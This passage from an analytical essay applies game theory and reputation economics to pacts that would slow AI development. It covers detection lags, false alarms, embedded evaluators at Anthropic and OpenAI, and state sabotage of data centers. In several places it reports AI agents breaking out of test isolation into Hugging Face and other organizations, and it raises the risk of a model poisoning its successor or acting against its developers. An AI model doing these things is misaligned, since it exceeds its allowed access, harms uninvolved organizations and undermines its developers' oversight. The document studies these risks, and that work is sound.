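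Young's theoretical case for the scheme is only a sketch, and its two conditions on patience are inconsistent. With the payoffs of the running example, one requires δ to be at least 1/2 and the other requires it to be 1, because the second includes only one round of punishment. The incentives are also uneven, since losing access to the shared weights would hurt weaker members more than the strongest developer, which could race ahead most easily.

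Exclusion from shared safety testing has a more basic fault. If developers that tested one another's models expelled a member for cutting corners, its models would receive even less testing, and the others would learn less about what it was doing. The penalty would affect the public before it affected the offender's profits. Suspending the offender's vote on the rules while still testing its models would avoid this, though it would be a weaker penalty.

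Exposure is easier, since any rival with good evidence can publish it without racing or cutting anybody off. But exposure punishes an offender only if customers, employees or officials act on it. A rival's accusation is also easy to dismiss, because the rival stands to gain from it.

#### Sabotage between states

Governments have ways to punish a rival that companies do not. Fudenberg and Koh suggest their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China, and cite two proposals that rely on threats to sabotage or destroy a rival's data centers.

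Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang made one of these proposals in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that tried to gain sole control of the most powerful AI could expect its rivals to sabotage the project, with methods ranging from covert cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centers.

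Sabotage, unlike the other sanctions, could remove the danger at once by destroying the system a firm has built. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, capability above the threshold stays dangerous even during a pause, because the firm still has that system. The threat could deter without being certain. At a hazard of 0.7, a lone racer would hold back if it thought sabotage had a 3 percent chance each year of ending its business for good. At a hazard of 0.3, the chance would have to be 7 percent.

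A state that attacks another's data centers risks retaliation and perhaps war, so its rival may doubt that it would carry out the threat. The threat becomes believable if the state fears its rival's lead more than it fears a war. But a state that frightened might also act on a mistaken report and attack a rival that had kept to the agreement. Young likewise warns that the mere belief that a rival is making progress could provoke a preemptive strike. Only governments could use this sanction, because a company that attacked a competitor's computers would be committing a crime.

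The other proposal that Fudenberg and Koh cite is *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the AI Futures Project describes how the American and Chinese governments could delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until 2040. The group presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, reports that the group's individual estimates of the scenario's probability range from 3 to 15 percent. The group also puts the risk of the agreement breaking down or suffering serious damage in a ten-year period at about 48 percent.

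Spread evenly over the decade, that is a little over 6 percent a year. In the running example, this risk would lower a perfectly patient player's discount factor to about 0.94, still well above the 1/2 that grim trigger requires. A fragile agreement can therefore restrain both sides while it lasts, provided neither could gain so much from a single breach that the other's response would no longer matter.

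## What happens when rivals cannot see each other's conduct?

In the running example, B always knows by the next round what A has done. In the pacing model of AI developers, each firm sees the other's speed at every moment. But competitors cannot see most safety work, and an AI developer can use a new model internally for months before outsiders learn that it exists. Rivals may discover a breach long afterwards, or see only a sign that could have an innocent explanation.

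### Late discovery

Suppose B needs L rounds to discover that A has cut corners. This delay is the detection lag. A earns 5 in each of those L rounds and 1 in every later round. When L is 1, this is the original game, in which B responds in the next round. A has no reason to cut corners if

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5(1 − δ^L)/(1 − δ) + δ^L/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ^L, which means

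δ^L ≥ 1/2.

At a δ of 0.9, the left-hand side is 0.53 for a lag of six rounds and 0.48 for a lag of seven, so restraint holds for lags of up to six rounds. At a δ of 0.855, it holds for lags of up to four. For other payoffs, the 1/2 becomes (T − R)/(T − P), as in the formula without a lag.

| Detection lag in rounds | Minimum δ for mutual care | Highest payoff from lone corner-cutting that a pact can withstand at δ = 0.855 |
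|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 14.8 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 8.4 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 6.3 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 5.3 |
| 5 | 0.87 | 4.7 |
| 6 | 0.89 | 4.3 |
| 7 | 0.91 | 4.0 |

Meeting more often does not help if corner-cutting takes just as long to discover. Suppose the firms compete every quarter instead of every year, but B still needs four years to uncover a skipped test. Patience per round rises to about 0.96, the lag rises from 4 rounds to 16, and δ^L stays at 0.53. Axelrod's advice to make encounters more frequent therefore works only if each side also learns sooner what the other did.

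Breaches seldom come to light on a fixed schedule. Suppose instead that B has a chance q of catching A in each round in which A cuts corners. A then stays careful if

q ≥ (1 − δ)/δ,

which is about 17 percent at a δ of 0.855. At that rate B takes six rounds on average to discover the breach, although a pact with a fixed lag would fail at five. An uncertain date deters better because discovery might come at once, when the lost payoffs are worth most. Occasional audits can therefore be enough. If an audit finds a breach 80 percent of the time, as Young assumes, it would deter A even if the auditors came in only one round out of four, provided A could not predict which one.

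### False alarms

When B discovers the breach in these examples, it is certain of what happened. Edward Green and Robert Porter studied a harder case in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984), a cartel whose members cannot see how much the others sell. They see only the market price, which falls when a member sells too much but also when demand is weak. The members restrict their sales as long as the price stays above a certain level. Whenever it drops below that level, they compete as usual for a set time and then restrict their sales again.

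In equilibrium no cartel member cheats, and every member knows this, but price wars still break out whenever demand is weak enough. If the members excused a low price as probable bad luck, each of them could sell more without fear of starting a price war.

In the running example, suppose a suspiciously quick release has a 10 percent chance of occurring in a year when both firms test fully, and a 60 percent chance when one of them skips tests. After a quick release, both firms cut corners for a fixed number of years and then go back to being careful. At a δ of 0.855, four years is the shortest punishment that deters a breach. Neither firm then breaks the pact, but a false alarm still comes after ten careful years on average, so the firms spend four years out of fourteen cutting corners. This lowers each firm's discounted average payoff from 3 to about 2.57.

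If careful firms set off the alarm more than about 22 percent of the time, no punishment of this kind works, even a permanent one. False alarms make a quick release weaker evidence of a breach. They also reduce the pact's value, so a firm has less to lose by breaking it. If the rate of false alarms fell from 10 percent to 2 percent, three years of punishment would be enough, and the average payoff would rise to about 2.92.

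A firm that sees a rival release a product quickly must consider innocent explanations, such as better testing equipment. Suppose B had put the chance that A was skipping tests at 10 percent. With the same figures as before, a quick release should raise that to 40 percent, so A is still more likely to be careful than not. Retaliating would therefore probably punish a careful firm, but if B never retaliates, A can skip tests without fear of punishment. Between AI developers the mistake would do more harm, because a false alarm could start a race that nobody's conduct had provoked, adding to the risk of disaster.

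### Models that rivals have not seen

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh also consider developers that keep each new model internal for a fixed time L before deploying it. Until deployment, rivals cannot see the model, and it neither earns profits nor adds to the risk of disaster. A firm that secretly starts to race can therefore pull ahead for a time L before its rival responds. The rival then races too, but at the same top speed, so it never closes the gap.

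With r = 3, α = 2, β = 1, g = 1/2 and a hazard of 0.7, pacing is worth 0.40 to each firm, as before. Racing in secret is worth

1/2.2 − (1/2.2 − 1/2.7)e^(−2.2L).

With no lag this is 0.37, the value of a race between equals. As the lag grows, it approaches 0.45, the value of racing alone. It reaches 0.40 when L is about 0.20, so that is the longest lag at which the pact holds. If the unit of time is ten years, this lag lasts two years, and in that time the offender gains a lead equal to one year of development at full speed. Once the rival is racing too, that lead keeps the offender's profits about 10 percent higher than in a race between equals. These figures are an illustration, not an estimate of how much secrecy real developers could tolerate.

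The longest tolerable lag depends heavily on the hazard, falling to 0.09 at a hazard of 0.6 and rising to 0.61 at 0.9. The lag makes no difference when the hazard is outside the cutoffs of 0.5 and 1 from the model without a lag.

The model assumes that a hidden system is neither useful nor dangerous until its release. But Apollo Research, which tests AI models for signs that they deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that some of the most severe risks may arise while a company uses an AI model internally. The AI model might, for instance, try to poison its successor. Developers also use unreleased AI models to speed up their research, so a secret lead might keep growing after the rival had found out. That would make secrecy more tempting than the formula implies.

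### Stopping without seeing

*Racing to Ruin* examines when two rival firms permanently stop developing a technology. A disaster can happen only while at least one of them is still developing, and a firm that has stopped keeps earning from what it has built. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, neither develops beyond the point where it would stop if its rival's technology stood still.

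Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that news of a stop arrives after a random delay. A firm that stops first falls behind while its unaware rival races on, and both remain exposed to disaster until the news arrives. In their numerical example, the discount rate is 0.1, the hazard is 1, α is 0.5 and β is 0.25. Per unit of current profit, a firm gets 10 if both stop now, 1.18 if both race for ever, and 0.74 if it stops and its rival never does. Racing for ever is an equilibrium if the news takes more than 15 units of time on average. If the news arrives sooner than that, the firms always stop eventually, but each would rather stop second, so they hold out for a while. This overshoot shrinks as the news arrives sooner.

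Stopping is harder still if each firm suspects that its rival would race on whatever the consequences. There are two ways for sensible firms to stop. One firm can go first and hope that its rival follows when it hears the news, or both can stop at an agreed moment without waiting for proof. With an average delay of 2 units, the example gives these zones:

| Chance that the rival is rational | What can happen |
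|---|---|
| Low: below about 9% | Neither firm ever stops, so disaster is certain |
| Middle: about 9% to 17% | Rational firms may stop together at once, or race for ever |
| High: above about 17% | Rational firms may still stop at once, and are unlikely to race for ever |

Neither firm will go first in the middle zone, but going first becomes worthwhile in the high zone. When trust is 50 percent, the chance that two rational firms race forever is at most about 4 percent.

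These thresholds are low because the race in the example is so dangerous that even a small chance of a sensible reply justifies the risk of going first. If the hazard were 0.6 instead of 1, a firm would have to be about 38 percent sure that its rival would reply sensibly before it would go first.

Faster detection can also do harm. Suppose each firm puts the chance that its rival is rational at about 8 percent. If news of a stop takes between 2.3 and 4 units of time on average, the firms can still stop together. If it takes between about 0.6 and 2.3 units, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When detection is slow, a firm that keeps racing until it has proof that its rival has stopped runs a large risk. Faster news reduces that risk, so each firm prefers to wait for the other, and neither stops. A firm trusts the news enough to stop first only when the news takes less than about 0.6 units.

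In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, by contrast, a shorter lag in discovering a breach never makes pacing harder. The firms it describes already pace and do not doubt each other's rationality, so earlier discovery only makes a breach less profitable. Transparency may therefore protect an existing pact better than it helps distrustful rivals start one. An inspector who could confirm that both firms were ready to stop before either did so might avoid this problem, because neither would gain by waiting to see what the other did.

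### What outsiders can see of AI developers

Frontier developers publish system cards describing how they tested a new model and what risks they found, but these usually appear with the model, so they do little to shorten the lag. Anthropic's published estimates of its own acceleration show the delay. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. The card for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, estimated 1.9 in November 2026 after seeing results for models Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz adds that anyone looking only at the public models could have argued that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump.

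Apollo Research says that, until recently, outside testers also often came in late, examining a finished model shortly before its release. Testing at that stage could not have caught the failure behind the summer's best-known incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, because the failure arose much earlier in development. METR had already begun to look inside the companies, and in May 2026 it published a pilot report on the risk that AI agents working there in February and March might act against their developers' wishes. Fudenberg and Koh cite that report on the gap between what developers have deployed and what they hold internally.

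In September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. By the end of November both had begun to do so, on different terms. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* describes Anthropic's arrangement, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes OpenAI's.

| | Anthropic, announced October 15 | OpenAI, announced November 16 |
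|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six METR employees; also SecureBio and Accenture | Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce |
| Access | For METR, roughly that of Anthropic's own risk staff | Whatever each assessment needs, including unfinished models, source code and training data |
| Main limits | No customer data or privileged legal exchanges; model architecture only in special cases | No access to internal Slack messages, and restrictions on talking to staff |
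| Publication | Anthropic has no veto but can redact narrow categories fixed in advance | Assessors will publish reports |

Critics of OpenAI's scheme focus on the limits to assessors' access. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale says only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees at all. Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before any substantive talk with an employee the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but says their access falls short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised.

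Reciprocity depends on how much of what an evaluator sees reaches competitors. An evaluator who sees everything but publishes little leaves rivals almost as ignorant as before. METR's November study is the best evidence so far of how much gets through. Anthropic let METR's researchers examine internal data and interview staff from August 12 to October 29, in a project separate from the embedded team. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers.

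Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up could show others how to go faster. The details that would let rivals verify Anthropic's conduct may also help them speed up. Competitors therefore have to rely on METR's judgement, and METR is uncertain, giving a range of 1.3 to 3 for the speed-up.

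Some hidden progress came to light quickly. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models from METR's report that finished training between July and October. Rivals learned that these models existed within about four months at most, well under the two years in the worked example. But METR attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research and was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. Such progress makes a quick release harder to interpret, since a developer with better tools may look from outside like one that has skipped its tests.

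Embedded evaluators could reduce such false alarms by checking specific claims, such as that a developer had completed its tests before release. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes building assessments around verifying or refuting developers' safety claims. A rival would then need to know only the verdict, which reveals much less than the evidence.

OpenAI's pilots cover only part of what a pact to pace AI development would require. The four assessors will study whether models work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards and tests would reveal it. None of the tasks ITPro describes would measure how fast OpenAI's capabilities are advancing, which a rival would most want to know. OpenAI later published data on how its models' perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, has changed over time. Mowshowitz called this an excellent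 sign.

The pilots also have end dates. Apollo's team will stay for four months (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026), and Transluce's review will last six weeks (Transluce, *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). OpenAI knows when each team is due to leave, and unless others replace them, it could wait until then to cut corners. In the running example, a 17 percent chance of discovery keeps a firm careful only if it faces that chance in every round.

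## When does reputation make corner-cutting too costly?

Customers, engineers and regulators can penalize a firm for cutting corners, by leaving, resigning or opening an inquiry, without making its rivals less careful. Whether the threat of these penalties deters the firm depends on how much it earns from being trusted and how likely these groups are to find out what it did.

### What a good name is worth

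Many customers can't judge how safe a product is before they buy it, so they go by the seller's past conduct and pay more to a seller they trust. Let p be the premium that trust brings in each round. It is what a careful, trusted firm earns, after paying for its care, minus what it would earn once customers had stopped trusting it. A firm that skips tests saves an amount s this round. With probability q customers find out, and the firm then loses p in every later round, a loss worth δp/(1 − δ) today. Cutting corners does not pay as long as

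q × δp/(1 − δ) ≥ s.

At a δ of 0.9, δ/(1 − δ) is 9, so the prospect of losing the premium deters savings of up to nine times p if discovery is certain. If customers discover only one breach in five, it deters savings of up to 1.8 times p.

| Chance that customers find out | Largest saving deterred at δ = 0.5 | At δ = 0.855 | At δ = 0.9 | At δ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0p | 5.9p | 9.0p | 19p |
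| 50% | 0.5p | 2.9p | 4.5p | 9.5p |
| 20% | 0.2p | 1.2p | 1.8p | 3.8p |
| 5% | 0.05p | 0.29p | 0.45p | 0.95p |

These figures assume that customers never come back. If they return after three rounds, a δ of 0.9 deters only savings of up to 2.4p, even if discovery is certain.

The condition also explains why outsiders in the running example had to lower A's income by a little over 2.3 a year when B never retaliated. At a δ of 0.855, 2 of that offsets A's gain from corner-cutting in each later year, and the remaining 0.34 makes up for the gain in the first year, before anyone knew.

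In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Klein and Leffler (1981) showed why a firm needs a price premium to stay honest. They imagined a market where no court enforces promises about quality, managers put no value on honesty, and every customer hears at once when a firm cheats. Even there, firms cheat if competition has driven prices down to cost, because a firm that earns nothing on future sales loses nothing when its customers leave. To keep a firm honest, the price has to exceed the costs it could recover by putting its money and equipment to other uses. Adam Smith had noticed the same pattern in wages. He thought goldsmiths earned more than equally skilled workmen because customers trusted them with precious metal.

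A higher price also makes cheating more profitable, since the firm collects it on shoddy goods too. Klein and Leffler found that a high enough price still keeps a firm honest unless it could expand its sales enormously while cheating, by more than twentyfold at an interest rate of 5 percent. A software company comes closer to that exception than a carmaker because it can serve new customers at little extra cost.

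A firm may have paid in advance for its premium, even though the premium looks like monopoly profit. *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (Shapiro, 1980) models a newcomer that has to sell careful work at the price of careless work until customers have seen its quality. The later premium repays that loss. The early loss resembles a bond, a deposit that someone forfeits by breaking a promise, because the newcomer recovers the money only as long as it keeps doing careful work.

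Shapiro's premium equals the interest rate multiplied by what the firm could save by dropping to the lowest quality the law allows, divided by the chance of discovery. This is the same condition as above, where a δ of 0.9 corresponds to an interest rate of 11 percent per round. Careful firms would need an unusually large premium for safety features, which Shapiro gives as an example of something buyers find hard to judge even after purchase. They would also need a larger premium if customers bought rarely or were slow to notice a decline. Shapiro (1982), in *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation*, argued that reputation can work only imperfectly because it rewards quality only after a delay.

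Law complements reputation by reducing what a firm can save by cutting corners. Suppose full testing costs a firm 10 a round, the law requires no tests, δ is 0.9 and customers discover one breach in five. The premium then has to be about 5.6 to keep the firm careful. If the law required tests worth 6, and inspectors enforced it, the firm could save only 4 by cheating, and a premium of about 2.2 would be enough. Customers who wanted the cheap, untested version could no longer buy it, which Shapiro counts as a drawback of minimum standards.

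### What customers infer from a record

So far customers have followed a fixed rule, paying the premium until they catch the firm cutting corners and never again. But a customer needs a reason to think that last year's conduct helps predict next year's. Economists usually supply one by assuming that firms differ in ways outsiders can't see. Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, define a player's reputation as what others believe about its unknown characteristics, which they use to predict what it will do.

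A chain store's threat to fight newcomers in each of twenty markets collapses if everyone knows that it will give way in the last one. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, showed that a small doubt about this can restore the threat. Suppose each newcomer thinks there is a one in ten chance that the store enjoys price wars, and each would lose as much in a war as it would gain by sharing the market. The first seventeen newcomers then stay out. Even a store that hated price wars would be certain to fight any of the first sixteen, because giving way once would reveal that it hated them, and every later newcomer would enter. It might give way to the seventeenth, but the chance of that is too small to make entering worthwhile. Only when three markets remain is the reputation worth so little to the store that a newcomer takes the risk.

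A firm can imitate carefulness for the same reason the store imitates aggression. If customers think a firm might be one that never skips a test, it has something to lose by being caught, even if it would gladly skip tests. Milgrom and Roberts found that a reputation is worth more the longer the firm expects to use it and the higher its discount factor.

The imitation lasts only while customers can see clearly what the firm does. *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2003) studies a long-lived player whom others judge by unreliable signs. In the earlier example, a suspiciously quick release happens in 10 percent of years when a firm tests fully and in 60 percent when it does not. If a customer thinks a firm is equally likely to always test fully or never do so, one quick release should lower the customer's confidence that it tests fully from 50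 to 14 percent. A customer who was 99 percent confident should still be 94 percent confident.

When customers see a firm's conduct only imperfectly, a firm with an excellent reputation loses almost nothing from one lapse, so it has a reason to lapse now and then. Over the years its record shows more bad signs than a truly careful firm's would, and customers eventually work out which kind of firm it is. Cripps and colleagues proved that this happens with near certainty whenever the reputation is for conduct the player wouldn't choose in a single encounter. If customers saw everything, the reputation could last for ever, because the first lapse would end it and the firm would have a reason never to lapse.

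A reputation that fades can still be valuable while it lasts. In one of their examples, a firm earns 2 a round when it takes care and customers trust it, 3 when it cheats trusting customers, and 1 when it cheats wary ones. If the signs are as reliable as the quick release and customers know that the firm is purely calculating, even a very patient firm can average no more than 1.8. If there is a small chance that the firm is committed to care, a patient firm can average nearly 2 from the start, though this advantage wears off as customers learn about the firm.

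Cripps and colleagues suggest that a reputation lasts only if something keeps renewing customers' doubt about the firm, such as a chance that its character changes, perhaps under a new owner or chief executive. A long clean record is therefore less reassuring than it looks, since a firm with the best record has the least to lose from its next lapse.

### When one firm's failure taints the rest

Customers sometimes can't tell which firm was responsible, or don't try to. Klein and Leffler note that if buyers cannot identify the maker, poor work by one firm reduces sales across the industry. Suppose five firms look alike to customers, and a scandal at one of them lowers the industry's income by one firm's premium, p, spread equally over all five. With a discount factor δ of 0.9, certain discovery then deters corner-cutting that saves up to 1.8p, instead of 9p, because the offender bears only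 a fifth of the loss.

Shared blame also weakens a careful firm's incentive to stay careful. If each of four rivals has a 5 percent chance every year of a scandal that destroys trust in all five firms, a firm that has done nothing wrong has only an 81 percent chance of keeping its premium from one year to the next. This reduces its effective δ from 0.9 to about 0.73, so the prospect of losing the premium deters corner-cutting only when the savings are below about 2.7p.

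Tirole (1993), in *A Theory of Collective Reputations*, modeled how a bad reputation can last in a group, such as the members of a society or the workers in a firm. Outsiders see only part of each member's record, so they also judge members by their group. If one bad year tempts everyone into corruption, their records are already spoiled and they have less reason to be honest later. Newcomers meet the same suspicion, gain little by staying honest, and become corrupt too. In the model, a temporary lapse can leave a group corrupt for good, while an equally short crackdown on corruption has no lasting effect.

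If an industry behaves this way, a wave of scandals could keep damaging it long after the firms responsible had improved. Its members therefore have a motive to watch one another before scandals happen, which is why some industries have set up bodies to police themselves.

### How much markets have penalized unsafe firms

Researchers usually measure reputational loss with an event study, which compares the change in a company's share price when bad news breaks with the change expected from movements in the whole market. They then subtract direct costs, such as repairs and fines, and treat the remainder as an estimate of lost goodwill.

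Jarrell and Peltzman (1985), in *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers*, applied the method to recalls of drugs and cars. They estimated that the companies' value fell by about twelve times the direct cost of the recall. Competitors' shareholders also lost money, which would be expected if buyers had begun to doubt the whole industry. The result for cars is fragile, however, because Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly (1988), in *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers: A Reexamination*, reexamined the car recalls and found little evidence that the announcements had moved share prices.

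The more recent *Product Recalls and Firm Reputation*, by Jovanovic, uses recalls and share prices to estimate that reputation accounts for 8.3 percent of a firm's value. It also estimates that the market achieves only 26 percent of the welfare it could achieve if firms took the best possible care. By the first estimate, a firm that lost its whole reputation would lose about a twelfth of its value. That is a serious loss, but a firm could still be tempted to cut corners if doing so saved more than that, or if it saved less and customers were unlikely to find out. As a remedy, Jovanovic proposes a tax on recalls combined with a steady subsidy.

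Reputation ought to be an effective restraint on airlines, since a crash is public and kills the airline's own customers. Mitchell and Maloney (1989), in *Crisis in the Cockpit?*, compared crashes that were the airline's fault with crashes that were not. Share prices fell after the crashes that were the airline's fault and did not react to the others, which suggests that investors were penalizing airlines for carelessness.

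Others doubt that the penalty is large enough. Airlines insure against most direct costs of an accident but can't insure against losing passengers, so the risk of losing them might give airlines a reason to be safer. Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988), in *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation*, found that accidents had little or no effect on demand for flights before the United States deregulated its airlines, and found only weak signs of an effect afterwards. Airlines' market value fell measurably after accidents, but by little compared with the total cost to society. Scheraga and Ornstein, in *Market forces and airline safety*, found large movements in share prices after accidents, but attributed them to investors using airline shares for short-term trading and concluded that these movements give airlines no direct reason to be safer.

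Comparing the penalty with the social cost shows whether airlines have as much reason to prevent crashes as the public would like. Whether they are tempted to skip an inspection depends instead on how the expected penalty compares with the price of the inspection. Here the small size of q is a bigger problem than the size of the penalty. If a crash would cost an airline nine years of premiums, and skipping a round of inspections raises the chance of a crash by one in a thousand, the expected loss is less than 1 percent of a single year's premium. Since planes rarely crash even after poor maintenance, passengers who judge airlines by their crashes miss nearly all the corner-cutting.

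Profits seem to matter too, since less profitable American airlines have tended to have higher accident rates, particularly among small and midsize carriers. The bond theory predicts this because a less profitable carrier has a smaller premium to lose. But struggling airlines may have had less money for maintenance, and we can't distinguish the two explanations using the accident figures.

One way to raise q is to let customers see how careful a business is before an accident happens. In 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display their hygiene inspection grades in the window. In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Jin and Leslie (2003) found that inspection scores rose, customers became more sensitive to hygiene, and hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by about 20 percent compared with the rest of California. The fall was too large to be explained by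 diners switching to cleaner restaurants, so Jin and Leslie concluded that restaurants had become cleaner.

Restaurant hygiene grading was for years a standard example of disclosure working. Then Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, used better data to recheck the finding that grades reduced illness, and it didn't hold up. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had struck Southern California before the grades appeared, and illness then fell just as much in neighboring counties that had not changed their grading. Restaurants probably did respond to the grades, since their scores rose, but it is unknown whether fewer people fell ill as a result.

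The studies based on share prices measure shareholders' losses, but shareholders don't decide whether to skip a test. A manager who expects to move to another job before a defect appears may care more about this year's costs than about a fall in the share price four years from now.

### Harm to customers and harm to strangers

The customers in these cases were hurt or feared they would be. But a steel mill that poisons a river usually harms people who buy nothing from it, and its customers get the same steel as before. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) compared the fall in companies' market value with the fines, damages and clean-up costs they paid for breaking environmental rules. The companies lost about as much value as they paid in legal penalties, and those with larger penalties lost more, so little or none of the loss could be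 attributed to lost goodwill.

The polluter's price premium was not at stake. Customers pay extra for qualities that benefit them, and they rarely benefit from a clean river downstream. Some buyers care about the people who live there, and campaigners can organize boycotts, but each buyer can leave the sacrifice to others. The people downstream have no purchases to withdraw, so they have to rely on courts and politicians.

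Reputation among customers reliably protects strangers only where the same precaution protects both groups, and this can vary within a single industry. A carmaker that fits weak brakes endangers both its buyers and pedestrians, so buyers who insist on good brakes protect pedestrians too. But a carmaker that makes its cars heavier protects its buyers while putting pedestrians in more danger.

### Who could penalize an AI developer?

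An AI developer that cuts corners can hurt its own customers, for instance by releasing a system that leaks their data or gives bad advice. Other lapses mainly endanger people who may never have used its products. A criminal might use a poorly guarded model against a hospital, or a system might escape control during testing. The groups that could penalize a developer differ in what they see and what they stand to lose.

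| Audience | What it can see | What it may lose by corner-cutting | What it can withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual users | Faults in the answers they get | Little, unless a fault affects them | Subscriptions |
| Business customers | Reliability, leaks, the terms of a contract | Money and their own customers' trust | Large contracts |
| Employees | Much of the safety work | Their own safety as members of the public, and the value of their shares | Their labor |
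| Investors | Mostly what the company reports | Money, if an accident brings lawsuits or new rules | Capital |
| Regulators | What the law or outside evaluators let them see | Public confidence | Permission to operate, where the law gives them that power |
| Strangers | Usually nothing until the harm is done | Potentially the most | Nothing, except through courts and politics |

Employees are the best informed, but they give up more by resigning than users do by canceling a subscription, and the most obvious new employer is a rival developer. If the most careful engineers leave, the company becomes less careful, so this penalty can add to the danger, as a rival's retaliation can. An employee who stays and reports a breach to an evaluator or regulator does more good, because the report raises q.

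Business customers can withhold money from AI developers, and they have reason to care about some kinds of safety. If an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, breaks into a stranger's network, companies that let the same developer's agents into their own networks can take it as a sign of what might happen to them, as in the models of hidden character. A steel mill's customers, by contrast, learn nothing about the quality of its steel from a spill in a river. Reputation should therefore restrain AI developers somewhat better than it restrained the polluters.

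Losing its reputation may be too small a penalty to stop an AI developer from cutting corners, even if the loss is certain and permanent. In the worked example of pacing, with a hazard of 0.7, a sanction had to take 12 percent of an offender's profits permanently to stop it from racing alone. Jovanovic estimates that reputation is worth 8.3 percent of the value of firms that recall products. The two figures come from very different settings, and an AI developer's reputation may be worth more or less than a manufacturer's. But if the proportions were similar, losing it would be a smaller penalty than the example requires.

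Customers may also reward developers for the wrong safety work. They notice when a chatbot insults them, but not whether its developer tested if it could help make a weapon. A developer that wanted to protect its reputation on a fixed safety budget would therefore spend more on preventing insults than on testing for weapons risks.

### After the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. The agents were supposed to be isolated, and Hugging Face had no part in the test. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, before OpenAI had established that its own agents were probably responsible. The chance of discovery was high because the victim was a technology company able to notice an intrusion. If the agents had broken into an individual's account, that person might never have known.

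Revenue is the clearest public measure of what customers did afterwards, and it did not fall. In mid-August, The Business Times reported a figure of over $40 billion a year in *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO*. At the end of September, Axios reported almost $70 billion in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*, though it relied on unnamed sources and the two figures may not measure quite the same thing. Investors did not turn away either. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March.

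These numbers can't show that customers were indifferent. Demand for AI was growing quickly, and in early September OpenAI began to release a much stronger model, GPT-6 Astra. If the incident had driven away a tenth of revenue, revenue would have reached 70 billion instead of about 78 billion, and nobody could have detected the loss from the total alone. Contracts with months left to run may also have kept some business customers from leaving.

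Customers who wanted to leave OpenAI also had no obviously safer alternative. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three organizations during misconfigured tests, the Anadolu Agency reported. When leading rivals have similar lapses, customers may blame the industry as a whole, and the offender keeps its market share. Comparing OpenAI with Anthropic would not reveal this collective blame.

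Staff departures provide even less evidence. The resignation that drew attention that September was at Anthropic, where a researcher, Jacob Coxon, quit with a warning that AI could kill everyone. NDTV reported that he left before his shares in the company were fully his, which illustrates what an employee may have to give up to protest. His warning was about AI in general, so his resignation can't count as a penalty for what happened at Hugging Face.

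Officials reacted more visibly. In September Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the breach, according to Axios's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach*. By then the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American competition and consumer law, was also investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. Axios reported that this investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach, so the breach cannot have caused it, though it may have given the investigators more to ask about. OpenAI also paused some of its training for two weeks in August, at its own expense, and later joined Anthropic in promising access to outside evaluators.

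This pattern resembles what Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly found among polluters, where the harm fell on strangers and any penalty came from the law. But an inquiry may not lead to a penalty, and one incident in a booming market is weak evidence of how customers respond to lapses. A lapse that hurt a developer's own paying customers while its closest rivals had clean records would be stronger evidence.

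## When has industry self-regulation worked?

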